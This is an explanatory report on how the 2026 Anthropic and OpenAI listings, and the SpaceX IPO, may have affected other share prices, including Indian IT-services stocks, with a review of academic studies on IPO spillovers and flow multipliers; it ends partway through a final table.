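# Market effects of the Anthropic and OpenAI share listings in 2026

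## How one company's share sale can move other prices

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that develop large language models, the software behind the assistants Claude and ChatGPT. Both relied on private investors for years. During 2026, investors came to expect both companies to sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Anthropic did so in November 2026 and now trades on the Nasdaq. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, which investors expect in 2027.

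Well before Anthropic's first day of trading, commentators used the prospect of the two listings to explain movements in the shares of Indian IT-services companies, which build and run software for other businesses, in foreign holdings of Indian equities, and in the shares of chip makers and cloud companies. The strength of such an explanation depends on the mechanism behind it. Several mechanisms are possible, and some would move the same share in opposite directions.

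### From private rounds to the end of the lock-up

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Before its IPO, a company raises money in private rounds, negotiating a price with a limited group of investors. For example, Anthropic's Series H round of May 2026 raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, according to Anthropic (2026).

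To go public in the United States, a company registers its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. It may first file a confidential draft, so that officials can comment before competitors see the accounts. News of the filing often gets out anyway, through a company announcement or a leak. Later the company publishes its prospectus (the S-1), which discloses its accounts and risks. The banks managing the sale (the underwriters) then propose a price range and collect orders from funds, and they can raise or lower the range as orders come in. The company and the underwriters fix the price on the evening before trading starts. Compton (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* that Anthropic's range was $70 to $78 and its final price was $83.

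Only investors who receive an allotment pay that price. Everyone else buys after trading opens on the exchange, and the first trade can be well above or below the allotment price. Founders, employees and early backers usually cannot sell yet because of a lock-up, which often lasts about six months. The float, meaning the shares the public can trade, is therefore small at first and can jump when the lock-up ends, even though the company has issued no new shares. *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (Braun and Larrain, 2009) cites earlier work by Ofek and Richardson, who found that recently listed shares fall when their lock-ups expire. This is a little surprising, since investors know the date in advance and could have sold earlier.

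Reports of a company's value at its IPO use two measures. Basic market value is the share price times the number of existing shares. Fully diluted valuation also counts the shares that options and other awards could create. A company with 100 million shares at $10 and awards that could create another 20 million has a basic market value of $1 billion and a fully diluted valuation of $1.2 billion. The roughly $1.5 trillion valuation in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) is fully diluted. At $83 a share, it implies about 18 billion shares, of which the public offering made up about 6%. Headlines that rank Anthropic beside long-listed companies tend to compare this larger figure with those companies' basic market values, which overstates Anthropic's relative size.

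### Six channels and the price patterns they imply

The most familiar way a share sale moves other prices is through funding. A fund that wants $1 billion of a new share and has no spare cash must sell something, and it will tend to sell holdings that trade easily and that the new share can replace in its portfolio. Large, liquid shares similar to the new one should therefore fall around the time of the sale, on heavy volume. If the fall reflects only a few days of excess selling, prices should rebound once investors have rebuilt their cash, a pattern economists call price pressure. But if investors as a group must permanently hold more of a certain kind of risk, they will pay less for shares that carry it, and prices should not rebound.

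Analysts may also use the new price to value similar companies. Once an AI developer's shares trade at some multiple of its sales, analysts can apply that multiple to the others, and an exchange updates the price far more often than private funding rounds do. If so, shares in similar companies should rise when the underwriters raise the IPO price range and fall when they cut it. The need to fund purchases of the new shares should have the opposite effect, because a higher IPO price absorbs more money.

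A listing can make a company a stronger competitor. It brings in cash, creates shares the company can use to pay staff and buy other firms, and may reassure cautious customers. Rivals should lose value as the listing becomes more likely and recover if the company calls it off, with the weakest rivals moving most. Because this effect comes from competition for customers, a rival in another country should fall even if none of its shareholders would ever buy the new stock.

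A listing can also move the share prices of companies that already own part of the newcomer. If a listed company holds 10% of an AI developer whose valuation rises by $100 billion, its stake gains $10 billion. That is 0.5% of the owner's value if the owner is worth $2 trillion, and 10% if it is worth $100 billion. The owner may book a mark-to-market gain, which is a profit from revaluing a holding without selling it. Its market value should rise by roughly the gain on the stake when investors learn of the new valuation, which may be months before the gain appears in quarterly accounts. The stake alone would not explain a much larger rise.

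AI developers have promised chip makers and cloud companies large future payments, which they may not be able to meet from revenue alone. Money from an IPO makes these suppliers' orders more secure, so their shares should rise on good news about the listing and fall on bad news, such as a postponement. The effect should be strongest for suppliers that depend on one AI developer for much of their order book. Suppliers' bond prices should partly follow the same pattern.

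Index funds copy a stock index, so when a newly listed company joins the index, they must buy its shares and, unless savers put in new money, sell a little of every other holding. If the new company makes up 0.5% of the index, a fund sells about 0.5% of each existing holding. The selling pressure should be small and even across the index's existing members, and it should come on a date that the index provider publishes in advance. Many providers count only the float, so the first round of buying is far smaller than the headline valuation would suggest, and more buying follows as lock-ups expire.

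Several of these channels can affect the same share at once. A large cloud company may own a stake in an AI developer, rent it computing power and sell a competing model. If the cloud company's shares rise on the day of good IPO news, the stake, the orders and the yardstick could each explain the rise, while the competition channel would have pushed the shares down. Separating these effects requires comparing the company with others that have only one of these ties.

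### Evidence from earlier listings

Braun and Larrain tested whether a new share lowers the prices of its close substitutes. They collected 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets between 1989 and 2002, each worth more than $20 million and each the only listing of that size in its country that month. For every IPO they grouped the country's other shares into up to 17 industry portfolios. The theory behind the test can take a very simple form. When investors have a limited appetite for risk, the price of an existing share *i* changes by

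ΔPᵢ = −γ × Q × σᵢ

where γ is investors' aversion to risk, Q the quantity of new shares and σᵢ the covariance between the payoffs of share *i* and the new share, a measure of how far the two move together. A share that moves closely with the newcomer is a near substitute for it and falls most, and a bigger issue makes the fall bigger.

A newly listed company has no trading history, so its covariance with other shares is unknown when it lists. The local history of its industry also seemed unreliable, since two industries in a small market may move together only because one conglomerate owns companies in both. Braun and Larrain therefore used the covariances between industries from three decades of US returns. They then compared industries within the same country and month, which removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market.

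In the month of the IPO, an industry one standard deviation more similar to the newly listed company lost 0.40% relative to the others. The least similar group of industries beat the most similar group by 0.66 percentage points. There was no comparable effect in the month before or the month after. Prices did not rebound in the month after the listing, even though trading volume had returned to normal, which is evidence against price pressure alone as the cause. The estimated effect was more than twice as large for the largest third of IPOs as for the smallest third, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

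These are relative losses. The average market return in an IPO month was −0.30%, with a standard error of 0.70%, so the study offers no real evidence that a listing lowers the whole market. Braun and Larrain did not find the effect when they ran a similar regression on 283 IPOs in developed markets.

They attribute this to size and openness. Google's 2004 IPO raised $1.67 billion, about 0.01% of a US market worth some $16 trillion, while the average IPO in their emerging-market sample equalled 0.25% of its local market. Rich countries' markets are also open to investors from all over the world, who can absorb a new share. The 2026 listings are so large that the argument about size no longer applies, but the argument about openness still does, so the emerging-market results are only suggestive for Anthropic and OpenAI.

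*The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010), the standard reference on competition, reports that listed companies' shares fell when another company in their industry completed an IPO and rose when one withdrew its IPO. The rivals' operating performance also deteriorated after completed IPOs. The withdrawals are more persuasive evidence of a competitive effect. Companies often cancel listings because conditions have turned bad, which should also hurt their rivals, yet the rivals' shares rose.

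An IPO may come when an industry is already changing for other reasons. Spiegel and Tookes (2020), in *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?*, estimated a model of competition among a few firms to separate the effects of the IPO from those of the industry changes. They concluded that most of the change in rivals' performance came from industry trends that also lead companies to list, though in some cases the IPO itself improved the newly listed company's position. The same caution applies to AI. A developer whose products are taking business from established software firms has a good reason to go public, but those firms would be losing business even if it stayed private.

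Chinese regulators have at times suspended all new listings, which works somewhat like an experiment because it delays every company in the queue, regardless of its merits. *Competitive Effects of IPOs* (2021) used these suspensions and sorted listed firms by how much of the queue's value lay in their own industry and by how closely their returns had tracked a synthetic portfolio. Share prices suggested that investors expected firms to benefit when a suspension kept out companies with similar return patterns. More profitable and productive firms were less sensitive to competition from the queue. Both the supply of similar shares and competition between businesses therefore seem to affect share prices, at least in a market where foreign money plays a limited part.

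### How far can a sale move the whole market?

None of these studies measures an effect on the general level of share prices. The usual starting point for that is *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023), which estimates how much the total value of shares changes when an investor sells $1 of bonds and buys $1 of shares. In the simplest textbook model the total does not change, because prices depend on future dividends and the purchase does not alter those. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that the total rises by about $5.

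Gabaix and Koijen's explanation rests on the rules that funds follow. Suppose that funds required to keep 80% of their assets in shares own the entire stock market, and that a household moves $1 from bonds into one of them. The fund tries to buy 80 cents' worth of shares. No other fund wants to sell, so the price rises until the shares are worth 80 cents more. That gain makes the funds richer, so they must hold another 64 cents in shares, then another 51 cents, and so on. The total is $4, five times the original 80 cents. Funds that sell when shares look expensive would dampen the process, but Gabaix and Koijen find few with enough money to do so. Broker-dealers held less than 0.5% of US equities directly and hedge funds less than 5%, and hedge funds sold during the 2008 crisis, when others needed buyers.

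The estimate comes from quarterly US data for 1993 to 2018 on the shareholdings of large groups of investors, such as households, mutual funds and pension funds. Prices and purchases influence each other, so a simple correlation would not show how much purchases move prices. Gabaix and Koijen therefore isolate the part of each group's buying that common forces such as economic growth do not explain. They add these parts up, each weighted by the group's size, and measure how much prices respond to the total.

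Anthropic's sale came to about $107 billion at pricing, of which $81.3 billion was the public offering and the rest a private placement, a sale to chosen investors alongside it. If all US shares are worth a round $70 trillion, the sale is about 0.15% of the market. That is fifteen times the percentage for Google's 2004 sale and more than half the average in Braun and Larrain's sample. Gabaix and Koijen treat the effect as symmetrical, so withdrawing $1 from shares lowers the market's value by $5. If investors paid for the whole sale by selling other shares, a multiplier of 5 would imply a fall of $535 billion, or nearly 0.8%, which is smaller than the market's move on many ordinary trading days.

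Even that probably overstates the effect. The multiplier describes money moving between bonds and shares, whereas an IPO adds shares without itself moving money between the two. The calculation above applies only if the same pool of money has to hold more stock. If buyers had paid entirely out of bonds and cash, the inflow would have matched the new supply, and other shares need not have fallen. Expected flows also move prices less on the day they arrive, both in Gabaix and Koijen's model and in older ones, because investors have already allowed for them.

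The figure of 5 is also contested. Gabaix and Koijen polled economists before releasing the paper, and the median answer was zero both among the 192 who replied on Twitter and among the 102 from an online finance seminar. Standard models imply a multiplier of 0.05 to 0.1. Marginal Revolution's *This piece is proving to have legs* (2021) raised the worry that the hypothesis implies excess returns, because a patient investor should be able to profit by trading against flows that push prices so far. It is reasonable to reply that such investors are too small or too constrained, but that would have to stay true for decades.

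*Granular Instrumental Variables* (Hahn, He and colleagues, 2026) also raises statistical objections to Gabaix and Koijen's estimate. It shows that one identification strategy in their companion paper on method can fail, and that their estimate for the stock market relies on techniques suited to many investor groups, although the data contain only twelve. Its own method gives a multiplier of 4.5 to 5.1 for the twelve groups, but a specification test firmly rejects the assumption that all twelve respond to prices alike. For the six largest groups, which hold over 97% of the shares, the test does not reject that assumption, and the multiplier is around 9. Gabaix and Koijen's procedure gives negative numbers for the same six. Qian's *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023), which lets investors differ in their responses, estimates a price elasticity of −0.05, equivalent to a multiplier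 of 20. The newer work therefore disputes the size of the multiplier but does not support the textbook view. A study of IPO restrictions in China by Li, Pearson and Zhang, which Gabaix and Koijen cite, is closer to the present question and puts the multiplier between 2.6 and 6.5.

| Basis for the multiplier | Multiplier | Fall in US shares from a $107 billion sale | Share of a $70 trillion market |
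|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 0.05 to 0.1 | $5 billion to $11 billion | about 0.01% |
| Li, Pearson and Zhang, China | 2.6 to 6.5 | $280 billion to $700 billion | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| Gabaix and Koijen | about 5 | $535 billion | 0.8% |
| Hahn and colleagues | 4.5 to 9.4 | $480 billion to $1.0 trillion | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Qian | 20 | $2.1 trillion | 3.1% |

All the dollar figures assume that buyers fund the entire purchase by selling other shares. Under that assumption, only the effect in the last row is close in size to a bad week's fall in the stock market. The funding of one IPO could explain a fall of 10% or 20% in a group of shares only if the selling was very heavily concentrated in that group. Otherwise, the explanation must involve a different channel.

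### Event studies and the long-expected IPO

Economists usually test such claims with an event study. They choose the date on which some news arrived and use an earlier period to estimate how a share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the part of the share's move on the event date that this relationship does not explain. If a share usually moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, and it falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −1.8%. That is unremarkable for a share whose daily return often differs from the predicted return by 1.5 percentage points. Researchers therefore average over many events, as Braun and Larrain did with their 254 IPOs, so that the effects of unrelated news cancel out.

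An event study of one or two giant listings has too few events to average out other news, so an earnings report or a central bank decision on the same day affects the result directly. The method also subtracts the market's own return, so it can detect which shares gained or lost relative to the market, but not a general decline. If Anthropic's sale lowered all US shares by 0.8%, an event study would record an abnormal return of about zero for the typical share.

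Anticipation makes the effect even harder to measure, because prices start to adjust before the listing happens. Suppose a listing would cut a rival's value by 5% if investors were sure of it, and their estimate of its probability rises from 20% to 90% over six months of leaks and filings. The rival loses 3.5% during those months, while other news also moves its price, and only the last 0.5% when the listing becomes certain. A study of the first trading day would find almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the listing had no effect.

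Braun and Larrain had no announcement dates but still found an effect in the month of issue. They suggest that some uncertainty about an IPO lasts until the end of the process, noting that 885 IPOs were withdrawn in the United States between 1998 and 2006, and that this uncertainty makes it risky to trade ahead of the expected price moves. Much less uncertainty may remain for a company whose every step the press reports. In that case, the useful dates are those that bring a surprise, such as an unexpected filing, a cut in the price range or a sudden postponement. There are few such dates, and the best a researcher can do is check whether the shares of companies with the closest ties to the newcomer moved most on those dates, and whether those shares moved the other way when the news reversed.

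## February to May 2026: AI products and the fall in Indian IT-services shares

In February 2026 the Nifty IT, the index of large IT companies on India's National Stock Exchange, lost about a fifth of its value. The fall began days after Anthropic released automation tools and deepened when the company made a claim about old software. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet filed for an IPO.

### How IT-services companies earn money

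India's technology-services industry takes in about $265 billion a year, roughly 7% of the country's GDP, and the United States buys almost 60% of its exports, according to *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. The best-known firms are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Banks, retailers, telecoms operators and other large companies hire them to write software, connect it to existing systems and keep it running.

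The firms mostly sell staff time. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays a rate for every hour worked. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm quotes one sum based on its estimate of the hours. Maintenance contracts commit a team to fixing faults and installing updates for several years. Engineers in India cost much less than engineers in America, and a staffing pyramid, with many juniors under a few seniors, keeps the average cost down. Because they sell time, the firms have grown by hiring. TCS (2026) reported 584,519 employees at the end of March and annual revenue of $30 billion, or about $51,000 per employee.

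A coding agent is a language model that can read and change code, run tests and correct its own mistakes, while a person sets the task and checks the result. Junior staff do much of this work. The business most at risk is application services, which means building, testing and maintaining business software. According to the brokerage Jefferies, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI push raises analyst concerns over Indian IT services revenues*, application services bring in 40% to 70% of the firms' revenue. The share is around 40% at HCLTech and 55% to 60% at TCS, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree.

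Suppose a bank pays an IT firm to maintain its loan-processing software. The job takes 100 people working 1,800 hours a year each, or 180,000 hours in total. The firm bills $30 an hour and collects $5.4 million. Staff cost $20 an hour, which leaves a profit of $1.8 million before overheads. If coding agents cut the hours needed by 30%, the firm bills 126,000 hours at the same rate and collects $3.78 million, also 30% less. Its profit before overheads falls to $1.26 million if it can move the 30 spare people to other paying work at once, or to $180,000 if it has to keep paying them from this contract all year.

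A fixed price would only delay the loss until the contract came up for renewal and the client asked for the saving. Until then, the firm would keep its $5.4 million and make more profit on it. Renewals made up 50% to 55% of the contract value that TCS signed in the first three months of 2026, its chief executive K Krithivasan estimated in TCS's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026). To get back to its old revenue, the firm in the example needs 43% more work, and most of the disagreement about Indian IT is over whether that work exists.

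### The February fall

On Friday 30 January Anthropic added plugins to Cowork, its agent for office tasks. A plugin bundles instructions, commands and data connections to specialize the model for one job. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* presented eleven plugins for work such as sales, finance, legal review, marketing and customer support, but none for maintaining a company's software.

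Data and software shares in the United States and Europe fell first. The selling reached India on Wednesday 4 February, when all ten Nifty IT stocks traded lower during the session (Kumar M and Tandon, 2026). The index closed 5.87% lower at 36,345.65 (Dutta, 2026, *Indian IT Stocks Plunge as AI Disruption Fears Spread*). It was the index's sharpest one-day fall since 23 March 2020, early in the pandemic, according to Rediff's *Worst Week In 4 Months*. Investors were also reacting to the American data-analytics company Palantir, whose automation claims had raised fears of shorter projects.

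Shares in Infosys, TCS and other large Indian IT firms fell sharply during trading on 13 February, the day after Anthropic announced a new funding round. A second fall followed Anthropic's claim that Claude Code, its coding agent, could modernise the legacy programming languages that run on IBM's machines. IBM's shares fell 13.2% on their worst day in more than 25 years, according to Zerodha's *Tech meltdown pushes Nifty below 25,450*. Indian IT shares then lost 4.7% on 24 February, while the broad Nifty 50 lost 1.1%, according to The Financial Express' *IT rout drags Indian markets* (2026). The United States had also made new tariff threats, but tariffs would not have affected software exporters in particular.

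The index fell 19.5% in February, its worst month since September 2008, and its ten members lost about $62.8 billion in market value, according to Rajeswaran (2026), *Foreign outflows from Indian IT stocks at 7-month high in February*. The falls on 4 and 24 February together account for about half of the month's decline.

The plugins were weak evidence of a threat to companies that maintain banking systems. JPMorgan called it illogical to infer from a few new tools that companies would replace every layer of their critical software, and Kotak Institutional Equities, an Indian brokerage, described the fall as "plenty of panic over a little flutter". The claim about legacy code was much closer to the Indian firms' work.

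Motilal Oswal, another Indian brokerage, estimated that AI could eliminate 9% to 12% of the industry's revenue over four years, or 2% to 3% a year. HCLTech's own estimate was also 2% to 3% a year, according to *For Indian IT, OpenAI, Anthropic may redraw enterprise tech battle lines* (Das, 2026). If the erosion stopped after four years and profit margins held, the shares should lose at most about 9% to 12%, which is less than the fifth they had lost.

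If the erosion never stopped, the loss would be far bigger. A company whose profits grow steadily is worth next year's profit divided by (r − g), where r is the return that investors require and g is the growth rate. With r at 11% and g at 5%, the shares are worth 16.7 times profit. If growth were permanently 2.5 percentage points lower, they would be worth 11.8 times profit, or 29% less. The actual fall of 19.5% lies between the two cases. That is roughly what one would expect if investors thought, without being sure, that the erosion would outlast the four-year forecast or would also reduce margins.

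The index had already lost roughly 12% between the start of 2025 and 3 February 2026. NITI Aayog put growth at the large Indian firms at only 3% to 5%, and American clients were cautious about spending for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The comparison with Anthropic's valuation

On 12 February Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $380 billion. *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation tops 77 Indian IT firms combined* (Mudgill, 2026) compared this with the $351 billion market value of all 77 companies in the IT index of the BSE, India's other large exchange. *Why Anthropic is Worth More Than India's Top 5 IT Giants Combined* (Outlook Business, 2026) put the combined value of TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra at about $257 billion on 25 February.

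The 77 companies had revenue of nearly $100 billion and profits of almost $15 billion in their last full financial year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects a recent short period over a full year, was $14 billion. Investors were paying about 27 times revenue for Anthropic and 3.5 times for the Indian companies. They expected more of Anthropic because of its growth, which by its own account was more than tenfold in each of the previous three years, while the Indian companies were growing by single-digit percentages.

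The comparison does not measure harm to Indian IT. Anthropic's valuation had roughly doubled since September, mostly because investors expected it to win business all over the world, and one company's value can rise without another's falling. The two figures also come from different kinds of market, since a group of private investors set the $380 billion price by buying about 8% of the company, while the Indian prices came from daily trading in which anyone who disagreed could sell. The totals also do not show which companies would lose work, or how much.

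### May: the AI companies start selling services

Until the spring, the fear was that clients would need fewer hours of work from their IT suppliers. In May, AI companies also began competing with those suppliers for the remaining work.

On 4 May Anthropic and three financial firms, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, announced a new company that will install Claude in clients' operations. Press reports put its size at $1.5 billion. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), the new company's engineers will work alongside Anthropic's, and its customers will be mid-sized businesses such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. At a network of medical practices, for example, the engineers would work with clinicians to build tools that reduce their paperwork.

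OpenAI (2026) followed on 11 May with the Deployment Company, which it controls and which starts with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and integrators. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, many of them possible customers for the venture. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that the consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey had invested. These firms may learn about OpenAI's plans early and pass the knowledge on to clients, or they may have helped to fund a company that replaces them.

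The main worry for the Indian firms is who gets to design the work. Phil Fersht, head of HfS Research, told Das that the ventures strike at the "core economic engine" of traditional services, large pyramids of staff paid for implementation and maintenance. Analysts feared that the AI companies would control how clients' operations run, leaving IT firms with the low-priced implementation work. Mahendra Dhillon, an adviser interviewed in *OpenAI, Anthropic move into services* (Rai, 2026), said the new way of working leaves almost no room for the 180-person team that used to do the job.

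In May that was a forecast. Tomoro had 150 specialists, while TCS had more than half a million people. Anthropic's venture was also seeking mid-sized customers, which some Indian firms had passed over. Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, had told investors in February that the company was not looking at such clients because the cost of selling to them is so different. OpenAI's venture is the more direct rival, since it is meant for organisations with complex problems in demanding settings.

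Reports on the ventures often cited the annual results that TCS had published on 9 April. The company's revenue in the year to March fell by 2.4% in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange-rate changes. This was the first annual decline since TCS listed, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Anthropic Take On India's Tech Giants in High-Stakes AI Battle* (2026).

The regional figures make this poor evidence of damage from AI. Revenue from clients in India, which had supplied 8.6% of the total, fell by 28.6%. That took about 2.5 percentage points off growth, enough to account for the entire decline. Revenue grew by 0.2% in North America, where AI tools had spread early and where TCS earns nearly half its revenue. Revenue outside India was flat overall, which is weak for a company used to growing, but not a collapse. HCLTech, which sells similar services, grew by 3.9% in the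 same year (HCLTech, 2026). Most of the year had passed before Anthropic released its plugins, so the accounts could not have shown much of their effect.

### The reply from Infosys and TCS

The Indian firms had been signing agreements with the AI companies since the winter. On 17 February Infosys (2026) announced a collaboration with Anthropic to build AI agents, first for telecoms and then for financial services, manufacturing and software development. TCS reached a broader agreement with OpenAI. Employees across the Tata group, to which TCS belongs, get OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT, and the two companies build and sell industry-specific agents together. TCS's data-centre business will also build 100 megawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI, with an option to expand to 1,000 megawatts. TCS's chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, said in April that a partnership with Anthropic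 would follow soon. Anthropic and OpenAI still set up their own services companies a few weeks later.

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, made the fullest case for the industry at Infosys' *Investor AI Day 2026* (2026), also on 17 February. He argued that AI models improve much faster than large companies can put them to use. Such a company may run mainframes from the 1960s beside software from every decade since, with its data in separate stores and hardly anyone left who knows how the parts connect. Many spend 60% to 80% of their IT budgets on upkeep. Tools that write new code do not help much with these systems, because the hard part is finding out what the old code does and what depends on it.

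Nilekani thought a better model would change little until someone had cleaned up the old systems, and that AI had finally made the clean-up affordable. He also expected companies to build more software and buy less of it ready-made, and to pay firms like Infosys to build it. He saw no shortage of work, but thought some firms might carry out the change badly.

Anthropic gave this some support in May, when it announced that integrators, the firms that fit new technology into a client's existing systems, lead the work for the world's largest enterprises, and that demand was outpacing any single way of delivering Claude. Anthropic has an interest in keeping those partners friendly, but it would have little reason to invest in them if it could manage without them. HSBC's analysts, quoted in The Core's *From Boon To Bane*, also thought AI models were unsuited to replacing major business software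 wholesale.

Reports often credit Nilekani with an estimate that AI services will be worth $300 billion to $400 billion by 2030, but Infosys (2026) took it from a study by McKinsey and Nasscom, the Indian industry's trade body. Infosys appears to mean the world market, and the figure exceeds the Indian industry's present revenue. India has about a fifth of global technology services. A fifth of the new market would be $60 billion to $80 billion, before subtracting the revenue that AI removes from existing contracts.

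Parekh conceded at the same event that this loss was visible, though neither large nor accelerating. He added that clients already expect price cuts to match what the models can do, before Infosys can achieve the savings in practice. So the slow adoption that Nilekani found reassuring can also hurt the firms if they have to cut prices before their costs fall.

There is a strong case that clients will go on needing integrators, but it does not establish how many hours integrators will be able to bill. Srikanth Velamakanni, a Nasscom leader, said in February that AI could turn a billion-dollar project into a $100 million one, in which case the industry would need ten times as many projects to maintain its revenue. Parekh answered that demand for software could grow a hundredfold while developers became ten times as productive, which would create far more work than there is now. But his conclusion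 depends on the hundredfold figure, which he got from a conversation with someone who was building an AI model.

Krithivasan was more cautious. He expected growth in TCS's AI revenue, then running at $2.3 billion a year, to eventually exceed the fall in revenue from older work, but declined to say when. He had seen no clients postpone projects to wait for better models, and would not attribute any particular change in their inquiries to Anthropic's February releases.

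### A fall before the filings

These share-price falls came months before either AI company filed for an IPO, and those of 4 and 24 February followed news about what Anthropic's products could do. Investors may already have expected a listing some day, but news of a legal plugin or a tool for old IBM code seems unlikely to have changed their estimate of its date or size.

The trading on 13 February is harder to interpret. TCS's shares fell by as much as 6.3% during the day, just after Anthropic announced its $30 billion private round. New money strengthens a rival whether it comes from private investors or from the public. But Anthropic also reported new sales figures in the announcement, including a doubling of Claude Code's run-rate revenue since the start of the year, and it is impossible to tell from prices which part of the news caused the fall.

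Investors don't seem to have been selling to raise cash for AI shares either. Foreign investors sold $1.85 billion of Indian IT shares in February, but they bought more Indian shares overall than in any month since September 2024. The selling was also small compared with the $62.8 billion loss in value. Even if each dollar of selling lowered market value by $5, as Gabaix and Koijen estimated for the whole US market, it would account for about $9 billion of the loss.

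A fall caused by a burst of forced selling should also have reversed, but TCS closed at 2,587.75 rupees on 9 April, less than 0.5% above its low of 13 February. This fits a lasting cut in what investors expected the firms to earn, though it is only weak evidence because war in Iran had unsettled Indian shares in the meantime. Blaming the listings for low prices in Indian IT would require evidence of a further fall, separate from this one, on a day when the news was about the share sale.

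## June and July 2026: the SpaceX listing and the confidential filings

News of the share sales began on Monday 1 June, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company gave no price, number of shares or date, and said the sale would depend on market conditions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that trading could start as soon as the autumn.

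OpenAI followed a week later. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company said it was announcing the draft only because it expected the news to leak. It had not decided on timing and warned that "it may be a while", since some of its plans were likely to be easier as a private company. Because both filings were confidential, investors still had no prospectus for either company.

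Anthropic's private valuation was $965 billion after its May round, above OpenAI's for the first time. OpenAI's was $852 billion, from a round that raised $122 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) got its total by adding about $1.8 trillion for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to those two valuations. Investors would have to find only part of that total if the companies sold only some of their shares. A company worth $1 trillion that sells 6% of its shares takes in $60 billion.

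Of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, only SpaceX listed that summer, so its IPO was the first test of whether the market could absorb a sale on the scale investors expected from the other two. SpaceX had acquired Musk's AI company xAI in February and planned to spend part of the proceeds on AI computing.

### SpaceX's sale and its first seven weeks

On 3 June, SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at a fixed price of $135 each rather than a price range, giving it a basic market value of roughly $1.77 trillion, as Fortune (2026) reported. The sale raised $75 billion, the most in any IPO. The underwriters also fully exercised their option to buy 15% more shares at the same price.

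That brought the total to 638.9 million shares, worth $86.2 billion at the offer price. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gave the proceeds as about $85.7 billion. The difference roughly equals the underwriters' $500 million discount. The float was just under 5% of the company.

SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June. They opened at $150 and closed at $160.95, 19% above the offer price (Michigan Public, 2026). They reached their highest close, $201.80, on 16 June, and soon afterwards fell 16% in a single session (Quartz, 2026). By 8 July they had slipped to $148.26, below the opening price (Financial News, *SpaceX Falls Below Its $150 Opening Price One Month After Listing*, 2026). They first closed below the offer price on 16 July, at $131.11 (Redmond, *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch*). On 31 July they closed at $108.37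 (Axios, *SpaceX is testing market gravity*, 2026), 20% below the offer price and 46% below the highest close.

Reuters' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time* (2026) attributed the fall to several causes, including profit-taking, possible interest-rate rises and concern about debt-funded AI spending. SpaceX had itself borrowed $25 billion in the bond market in June. Investors were also anticipating the first lock-up expiry on 6 August, when employees and some early backers would be free to sell 911.5 million shares, more than the entire float.

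None of those shares had reached the market by the end of July. The float had not changed since the underwriters took their extra shares in June, so the price fell because of weaker demand. Investors may have been willing to pay less partly because they expected more shares to be sold later.

### Could the market find $500 billion?

On 2 June the television host Jim Cramer asked what investors would have to sell to raise $500 billion. He listed about $100 billion each for SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, and $80 billion for Google's owner, Alphabet, according to Invezz's *As Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI IPO hype builds, markets face liquidity questions* (2026). Alphabet had just announced its share sales, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire and $40 billion that it would sell gradually at the market price.

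Analysts at EPFR, which tracks fund flows, made the same point more soberly. They wrote in a note quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, Alphabet Fundraisings Test Equity Demand as IPOs Loom* (2026) that Alphabet's and SpaceX's sales in quick succession could force investors to move money out of existing shares. Bob Elliott of the asset manager Unlimited Funds added that large technology companies were slowing their buybacks, according to Axios' *SpaceX's arrival heralds a wave of new stock* (2026). When a company buys back its own shares, investors receive cash that they can put into other shares, so fewer buybacks would leave less cash for the new issues.

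The usual reply was that the sales were small compared with the market. Sri (2026) reported that Ed Yardeni, a market strategist, expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to raise $200 billion between them, against $75.6 trillion for all US shares. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026) gave J.P. Morgan's figures of over $260 billion of new shares for the year, against more than $65 trillion for the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), Deutsche Bank's strategists looked at earlier waves of IPOs and concluded that strong markets lead to new issues, which then have little effect on prices. This finding is only mildly reassuring, since companies tend to list when prices are rising anyway, and the rise can hide a modest drag from the new supply.

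Goldman Sachs strategists did not expect record issuance to end the bull market in 2026. But they found that in large IPOs with initial floats below 10%, the float typically grew to around 46% of the company within a year. Similar growth at the newly listed giants would add about $1 trillion of tradable shares by 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

| Estimate of new shares | Amount | Share of a $75.6 trillion market | Fall in other US shares at a multiplier of 5 |
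|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's sale | $86 billion | 0.1% | 0.6% |
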